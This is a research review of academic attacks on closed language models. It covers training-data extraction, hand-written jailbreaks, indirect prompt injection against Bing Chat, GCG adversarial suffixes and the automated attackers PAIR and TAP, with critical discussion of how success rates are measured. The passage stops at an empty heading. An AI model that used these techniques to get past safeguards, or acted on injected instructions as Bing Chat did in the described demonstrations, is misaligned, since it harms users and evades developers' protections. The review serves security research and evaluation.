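# Low-cost academic attacks on closed AI models

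## Closed models, API access and what counts as an attack

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and eight colleagues recovered more than ten thousand passages of training text from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, by sending it queries. The queries cost $200, according to their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

ChatGPT ran on a closed model, which means that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and outsiders can use the model only as a service. Customers use it through a chat page or through an API, a paid interface that lets their programs send text to the model and receive its output. Researchers in this field say a closed model has been attacked when someone, without breaking into the developer's computers, sends requests that the service accepts and gets back something the developer meant to withhold, such as a harmful answer,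 a stretch of training text or a fact about how the model works inside.

### From a request to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z has probability e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. The service then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

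Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A token with a probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has about −4.6. An attacker who sees these numbers can tell whether rewording a prompt made a forbidden answer more likely, even while the model still refuses.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on billions or trillions of tokens of text. They then train it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it respond like a chat assistant. Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It makes refusals more likely without necessarily erasing what the model learned earlier. Nasr and colleagues concluded from their extraction that the methods of the time did not eliminate memorized text.

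A commercial service adds safety classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. When a customer's program sends a question about a pathogen, the request carries a key that identifies the account, the customer's standing instructions to the model and the question itself. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces, the request can also carry a code that distinguishes the product's end users from one another, which helps OpenAI detect users who break its rules.

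Screening may begin before the model writes anything. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers run on the request and again while the model responds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. If a classifier declines the request, the API returns a refusal signal, which can include a category such as "bio" or "cyber". If the request passes, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide that also covers the older GPT-5.6, describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that run as GPT-5.6 writes and can delay the text for several seconds while they review it.

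A harmful answer therefore has to get past the input classifier, the model's own training and the output classifier. Developers can use the refusal signal to route a blocked request to another model, but it may also help an attacker work out which layer blocked it. Monitoring can continue after the answer is sent. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and OpenAI runs delayed checks on GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model is pursuing goals its users did not set.

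### What an outsider gets

Commercial APIs have offered outsiders several kinds of access:

- Text output, which every API provides and which is enough for many attacks.
- Log-probabilities, and with them the power to bias the draw. OpenAI lets customers add a value between −100 and 100 to a token's score, and the extremes in effect ban the token or force it.
- Control over the start of the answer, or prefill. The customer writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there, which lets an attacker skip the point where a refusal would normally begin.
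- Sampling settings such as temperature.
- Fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. An attacker can choose examples that weaken the refusals.
- Image, audio and file input, which gives an attacker other channels besides typed text.

Developers of closed models withhold the weights, the training data and the gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights or the input would alter the output. Outsiders also cannot see how the safety classifiers work. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager treat this secrecy as a problem for safety research as well as a protection against misuse. They consider "structured access", in which a provider uses its API to give outside researchers the minimum access their work requires.

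Providers have since withdrawn several items on the list from their newest models. OpenAI tells customers to remove log-probabilities and temperature from any request that uses reasoning, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. Customers cannot switch off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model offers log-probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning models may never have offered them, since a contributor to the OpenAI user forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says they have been missing since o1-preview in 2024.

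Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefill for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that feature too, with Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, Opus 4.7 began to reject any temperature other than the default. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, only a summary on request, and Anthropic has a separate refusal category for blocked attempts to extract that reasoning.

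OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never used the service, and on July 2 it barred those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

Some models are not available to ordinary accounts. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, only to organizations that pass its verification programs, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to organizations it has approved.

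The companies gave no reasons when they announced the changes to prefill, temperature and fine-tuning, so the announcements alone do not show that attacks prompted the changes. An experiment from 2023 or 2024 that relied on log-probabilities or prefill may have no equivalent on a current model, and companies are retiring the older models. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo, the model line targeted in the $200 extraction, to shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some of its retired models.

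### Kinds of attack

A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attack uses its weights and gradients, which customers of a closed model can't access. Outsiders can work around this by developing the attack on a surrogate model, an open-weight model they download, and then trying the result on the closed target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which the attacker develops on the target itself.

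A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards exist to prevent. In the formal definition that Chouldechova and colleagues use, the attacker starts with a plain harmful request and transforms it, for example by adding text at the end or encoding it. The attacker can also leave the request unchanged and alter settings such as the temperature. Sending the same request again can also count as an attack, because the definition includes a transformation that changes nothing. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. It is more serious than one that unlocks a single answer because the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

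The user is usually the victim of prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against its user or the company that operates it.

Extraction attacks try to recover training data. Nasr and colleagues define a string in a training set as extractably memorized if someone without access to that set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce the string word for word. Lack of access makes this harder than prompting the model with the first half of a document one already has and getting the second half. Membership inference has a more limited goal than either. It tests whether a given text was in the training data and need not recover any of it.

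### Measuring success

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests for which the attack obtains a compliant answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, another language model or a short program that looks for stock refusal phrases. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate counts goals rather than individual attempts, so a request that fails 49 times and succeeds on the 50th can count as a full success.

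If a model complies with each harmful request on one try in a hundred, the expected success rate is 1% with one try per request and an accurate judge. If the attacker gets K tries and any success counts, the expected rate is 1 − 0.99^K. A lenient judge might recognize every real success but also pass 5% of the answers that give nothing harmful away. The chance that any single try is scored as a success then rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, and retries add false successes as well as real ones.

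| Tries per request | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 95% |

The model behaves identically in all six cells. The arithmetic assumes that tries are independent and that every request is equally hard. A real judge may misclassify the same kind of answer each time, and retries would then inflate the rate less.

Published comparisons have given one method many more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft re-examined a result by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for a method that varies the sampling settings, against 31% for a well-known automated search. But their method had 392 tries per request (eight samples at each of 49 settings), while the automated search had one. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try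 becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. When the Microsoft team repeated the experiment, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate over 49 tries climbed.

They also sent 160 unmodified requests from another benchmark to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and scored 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original benchmark had reached 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. Llama 2's percentages are little evidence about the models of 2026, but the baseline applies to any model that samples its answers, so a new attack that uses 50 tries ought to beat the unmodified request sent 50 times.

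The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a 100% success rate when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model, Qwen3, graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even the 42% is hard to interpret, because the researchers could not determine whether the extra successes from resampling came from knowledge the model normally suppresses or from incoherent text that the evaluator wrongly counted as successful.

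A comparison can also mislead when the same judge scores every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both truly comply half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has more false positives on one model than on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. Some of the requests may also not be forbidden. The team checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in the same benchmark of 160 and found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

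### "Academic" and "low-compute"

In this report, a low-compute attack needs an ordinary paid account, or a surrogate model on hardware that one university group could own or rent, and costs from a few dollars to a few thousand in total. The term excludes attacks that require training a large model from scratch. The query bill is only part of the total cost. Nasr and colleagues also assembled nine terabytes of public web data to check that ChatGPT's output was training text, and their $200 query bill does not cover that work.

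Academic research here means research with at least one author who lists a university affiliation. It may not be independent of industry, since many of the best-known papers had authors from both universities and companies. The team behind the $200 extraction, for example, came from Google DeepMind and five universities. Researchers also move between the two. A. Feder Cooper was affiliated with Cornell on that paper in 2023 and with Microsoft Research on the 2026 critique of success rates.

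## Attacks written by hand and why safety training fails to stop them

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users began writing jailbreaks by hand and sharing them on social media. Some told the model to play a character with no rules, and others disguised the request or forbade the model to apologize. In *Jailbroken*, Berkeley researchers Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced such tricks to two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

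### Two explanations and their test

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with predicting text and following instructions. In a prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favors following it. A refusal is then unlikely, because text that opens with eager agreement rarely turns into one. Refusal suppression works similarly, by forbidding the words that refusals usually contain.

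Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining text is far more varied than the examples used in safety training, so a model can understand kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably included few or no examples of them.

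If an attack works because objectives compete, the wording of the forced opening should matter, and replacing it with a neutral greeting should make the attack largely ineffective. If an attack works because of mismatched generalization, an encoding should succeed only on a model that can read it, so a more capable model can be easier to attack than a weaker one.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt formats, including the unmodified request, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, set the temperature to zero and labeled the answers by hand. The table shows the share of requests that received an on-topic answer.

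| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 0% |
| Forced agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Forced neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal words forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-4 results fit the first explanation, although the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven requests against two. Claude refused every request with either opening. As for the second explanation, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests and gave unclear replies to 91%, apparently because it couldn't read them. The combined attack also worked on 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing it, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

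Training against one known jailbreak did not protect Claude v1.3 from others. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which also refused a harmless question framed in the same role-play. But for every request, at least one other attack worked on Claude.

Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models would not solve the problem. More data and parameters leave the conflict between objectives in place, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence was indirect because they could not inspect either company's training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and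 the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

### Translation as a test of the second explanation

If safety training covers less than pretraining does, translating a harmful request into a language with little training data should make a model less likely to refuse it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this at Brown University in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the replies back. People then judged whether each reply engaged with the request.

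GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The often-quoted figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages (the other two were Hmong and Guarani), so the attacker gets four tries. Under the same rule, the figure was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% for four high-resource languages, so the extra tries can't account for the gap between the groups.

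About two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified or translated the text instead of acting on it. This kind of attack needs a language that the model knows well enough to answer in but has not learned to refuse in. Yong and colleagues regarded their result as a case of mismatched generalization, but acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works and could not explain why, because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

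### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) traced to the blurred line between instructions and data. The researchers, from Saarland University, the CISPA research center and a security company, called the attack indirect prompt injection.

A conventional program can keep its code separate from its data, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. The developer can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it, which makes the model less likely to follow them. But the model still has to interpret the page to summarize it, and nothing guarantees that a sentence in the page won't influence the output the way a sentence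 from the user would.

Greshake and colleagues tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in comments on pages stored on their own computers, so they didn't have to plant anything on the public web. In one demonstration, Bing Chat tried to persuade the user to reveal their real name, then offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. In others, it promoted a fake gift card or gave false summaries of search results. The hidden text often stated only the goal, and Bing Chat generated the persuasive wording itself.

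At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted one that arrived through a web page, a route its filter evidently did not cover. The group also built a mock email assistant, in which an injected message made the model forward that message to the user's contacts.

The researchers demonstrated that the attack was possible but gave no success rates, so it is unclear how often it would have worked. They also found that injections into GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, were much less effective once they were part of a larger program.

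### What still works on recent models

Developers have blocked many of the early tricks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 0.2% of the Base64 requests in Yong and colleagues' experiment, compared with 34% in Wei and colleagues' experiment, although the two teams used different requests. Three later studies tested newer models, most of them released in 2025, with attacks that keep the request in readable language but change its social setting, style or context.

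In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as deference to authority and shared identity. The team, based at the Wharton School, asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to synthesize six regulated substances. They wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control for each principle and ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

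The 35.3% baseline is not a typical failure rate, because the team chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The increase is more informative. It appeared in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle and was statistically significant in 19. Its size varied widely with the wording. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, highlighted one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt changed the person asking from an unknown woman to "your sister".

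Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In that condition, the model answered an easier chemistry question before the real one. The team interprets the effect as similar to people's wish to stay consistent, but the earlier answer also gives the model an example of compliance to continue from, which could explain the increase without a social cause. The other six principles raised compliance by an average of about 12 percentage points.

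Reasoning seems to help somewhat. In the team's preliminary study, compliance had risen from 33% to 72% for GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, though some of the requests were easier, such as insulting the user. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), two of the researchers said that compliance collapses when a newer model notices the tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler.

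Style alone can have a larger effect, but only on some companies' models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each one once to 25 models from nine providers. The 20 poems they wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average. Better evidence comes from 1,200 requests in a standard safety benchmark, which succeeded 8% of the time in prose and 43% of the time when DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, rewrote them as verse.

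DeepSeek's models went from 10% to 72% and Google's from 9% to 66%. OpenAI's rose only from 2% to 9% and Anthropic's from 2% to 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose. The word "universal" in the title is therefore too strong. The differences between developers also complicate Wei and colleagues' argument. In many models, refusals don't carry over to an unfamiliar style, as mismatched generalization predicts, but some developers have largely closed this gap on models far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

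Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people labeled 600 of the outputs as a check. Bisconti and colleagues report that the judges agreed well with the people, and they consider their rates a lower bound. That claim calls for caution because all three judges were also among the 25 models under test, one of them had written the verse, and the rubric counted "affirmative or compliant engagement" as unsafe even without usable detail. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (December 2025) noted that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

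The highest recent success rates come from *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from two universities in Hong Kong and mainland China. It reports rates above 93% on seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its method, called JARGON, relies more on scholarly context than on technical vocabulary. An attacking model opens a conversation about a real paper on AI safety, asks harmless questions about it and later presents the harmful request as part of the discussion.

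A pilot experiment on Gemini 3 Pro isolated the effect of the context. A paper from the same field as the harmful request produced harmfulness scores between 0.20 and 0.78 out of 1, depending on the topic. A single paper about jailbreaks produced 0.80 or more on seven of the eight topics. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate safety research with open discussion of every kind of harm. A developer can't simply train the model to refuse in such conversations, because real security researchers and pharmacologists need them.

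The 93% figure can't be compared with the poetry study's single-try rates because the attacker got many tries at each request. It had up to six trials of four conversational rounds, and at each attacking turn the program generated eight variants and kept the one scored as most harmful. If two rounds of each trial were harmless questions, the attacker had up to 96 chances per request. The figure is also harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored the variants, was one of the seven targets.

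Anthropic responds to findings like these by saying that its safeguards are layered. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," a spokesperson said in an article carried by The Indian Express. Hung and colleagues' pilot partly supports this. Safety classifiers on the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models blocked some of the scientific papers, such as those on virus synthesis, before the model could respond, but they did not block the papers about AI safety. None of the three studies tested Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the rates they report may not apply to the newest models.

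### Whether the answers are any use

A model that stops refusing can still give useless answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the Scots Gaelic attack on GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. One bomb-making answer had looked alarming when cut short, but the full version contained nothing anyone could act on. The same researchers, based at Berkeley, also tried 17 published jailbreaks. So few worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 that the researchers added a model stripped of its safety training to get enough harmful answers to study. Some of the jailbreaks may have failed because OpenAI had already made fixes by then.

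The StrongREJECT benchmark scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. Souly and colleagues compared this and several older scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. One older method, which checks for refusal phrases, overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01 on average.

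They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. Nobody can safely check whether a set of bomb instructions works, so they trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, broke those refusals with eight existing jailbreaks and marked the answers. Accuracy fell consistently, by up to 92%. Models that refuse mathematics are only a stand-in for models that refuse weapons questions, but the experiment checks whether a jailbroken model's answers are correct as well as whether it answers.

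The loss fits the second explanation, since the model may also handle badly an input strange enough to escape safety training. The loss should matter less for persuasion and scholarly context, which leave the request in ordinary language, though none of the three recent studies measured that. Meincke and colleagues came closest to testing usefulness. They counted an answer as full compliance only if it gave a substantive synthesis with specific quantities, temperatures or yields, and as partial compliance if it named reagents but withheld such details. According to Dolan, the 51.3% includes both full and partial compliance. Even a fully compliant answer could be chemically wrong, because the judge scored how much detail it contained and nobody tried the syntheses.

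## Automated search for jailbreaks

Writing a jailbreak by hand involves a lot of guessing, because a refusal gives an attacker almost no information about what to change. Automated methods instead search for prompts that improve a numerical score. The score may come from a surrogate model's gradients, a judge that rates the target's replies, or the log-probabilities that the target's API returns. Each kind of feedback requires different access, so removing one feature may stop one kind of search and leave the others working.

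### Suffixes developed on open models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues kept the harmful request unchanged and searched for a 20-token suffix to add to it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, called their method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

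They did not search for a suffix that produces one particular harmful answer, because most requests have many possible answers and such a suffix would fit only one request. Their target was an agreeable opening that repeats the request, which works for the same reason as Wei and colleagues' prefix injections. A prefix injection asks for the opening in plain words, whereas GCG looks for any tokens that make the opening likely, whether or not they make sense to a person. If x is the request plus the suffix and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the opening, GCG tries to minimize the loss

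L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_(H−1)).

The loss is zero when the model is certain to open with those words. A loss of 2.3 means there is a 10% chance that it will, and a loss of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but can change text only by swapping one token for another. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are some 640,000 possible single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each swap would lower the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It then draws 512 swaps at random from this shortlist, runs the surrogate on each to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps, that makes 256,000 evaluations.

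AutoPrompt, an older method, works like GCG but chooses one position to change before each step. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

To make the suffix universal, the researchers summed the loss over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To make it work on other models, they also summed the loss over several surrogates. They used two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's responses, and in one run also two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. The search required weights and gradients, so nobody could have run it through an API alone. It also required GPUs, and the Center for AI Safety supplied the computing power. Sending the finished suffix to a closed model required only ordinary access.

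The table shows the share of 388 new requests that each closed model attempted to fulfill.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus a plain instruction to agree | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
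| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The often-quoted figures come from the last row, which counts a request as successful if any of three short suffixes, or a long one made by joining them, worked. Google's PaLM-2 also got eight samples per prompt, or up to 32 tries per request. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%. Even the single suffixes worked far more often than the plain request on every model except Claude 2. One researcher then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work.

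Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, although the loss on the surrogates kept decreasing. The suffix was probably overfitting to quirks that only the surrogates had.

### Whether suffixes transfer reliably, and why

Later tests found much less transfer. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested closed models with GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, and never on two Claude models. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) tried 50 suffixes, of which four worked on GPT-3.5, eight on PaLM-2 and none on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

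Neither test was an exact replication. Chao and colleagues ran a new search for each request against Vicuna alone, which should produce suffixes that transfer less well than those developed on many requests and several surrogates. The closed models were also newer. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publication and expected their examples to stop working, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that updates may explain part of the drop. But updates can't easily explain the gap between 57% and 8% on GPT-3.5, because the higher rate came from the later version. The two teams also used different requests and judges, so the true rate is unclear.

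More recent work also describes the transfer as weak. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured how much each part of a prompt influenced the model's interpretation of it. One suffix's share fell from 63% on its source model to 35% on a target model. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defense for open models, found that suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred best to models with other architectures. Its defense reportedly suppressed this transfer effectively, but it lowered attack success on closed models by only 4.33% on average, possibly because there was little transfer to suppress.

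Zou and colleagues offered one explanation for the pattern in their results. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's responses, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copy. This fits the high rate on GPT-3.5 and the low rate on Claude 2, but not the 66% on PaLM-2. In a side comparison, suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across closed models, which a special link between Vicuna and ChatGPT would not explain. The researchers suggested testing their explanation directly by making similar copies of other models and seeing whether attacks on those models improved.

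Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open models. They trained a student model on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks developed on the student then worked better on the target, even though the training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests. An attacker might therefore build a better surrogate for a closed model by training it on the closed model's answers to thousands of harmless questions.

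The same researchers also applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 requests on 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether they represented the same harmless prompts as neighbors. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it was strong on the source model and if the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training are not the whole explanation. This partly challenges Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization.

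A second explanation concerns how a suffix changes the model's internal activations. In many models, researchers have found a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this vector to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals less likely. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models and measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from this direction. The push is a·v − a′·v, where v is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the plain request and a′ is the activation with the suffix.

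The suffixes that transferred to other requests were mainly those that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Requests that activated this direction less before a suffix was added were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained, by itself, less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

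The two explanations may be compatible, since similar models could have similar refusal directions. But similarity alone can't explain why jailbreaks transfer better from one model to another than the other way around. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Angell and colleagues' other factor, the jailbreak's strength on its source model, could explain this difference. Both teams needed access to internal activations, so outsiders can't check either explanation directly on GPT or Claude.

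### One model attacking another

Chao and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided the surrogate altogether. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another:

1. The attacking model receives the harmful goal and instructions to try logical appeals, claims of authority or role-play. It writes a prompt.
2. The target, which sees only that prompt and none of the earlier attempts, replies.
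3. A judge decides whether the reply is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the prompt, reply and verdict go back to the attacking model, which explains what it would improve and tries again.

The attacking model works much as a person would, but fatigue doesn't limit it. In the main experiments, PAIR ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with at most three attempts in each. It succeeded on 51% of 100 requests with GPT-3.5, 48% with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro. Successful attacks took an average of 33 queries on GPT-3.5 and 24 on each of the other two. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests with an early Claude model and none with Claude 2.1.

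The "twenty queries" in the paper's title excludes queries used in failed attacks. If every failed request used the full 90 queries, PAIR sent GPT-4 about 120 queries for each success. That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations, and PAIR needs no access to the target's weights. The success rates may be too low, because the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the replies that human experts had labeled as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, because it rarely labeled a harmless reply as harmful.

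Mehrotra and colleagues, from Yale, Google Research and the security company Robust Intelligence, extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacking model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator deletes those that have drifted from the harmful goal, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores its replies, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. The table compares the two methods on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages per request and exclude calls to the attacking model and the evaluator.

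| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

PAIR seems to have been capped at 60 queries, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2, where it never succeeded. TAP's larger budget may explain part of its advantage on Claude 3 Opus, but it can't explain the results on the GPT-4 models, where TAP needed fewer queries. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the branching, TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the early pruning, it fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled.

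Jailbreaks in ordinary language also transferred better than suffixes. Of 45 prompts that TAP developed on GPT-4, 31 worked on GPT-4o and five on Claude 3 Opus. Adding Llama Guard as a filter on the replies only lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 from 90% to 84%.

These rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, but the method still works on newer ones. Hung and colleagues' JARGON attack, which succeeded on models such as GPT-5.2, uses a similar loop.

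### Search using the target's own probabilities

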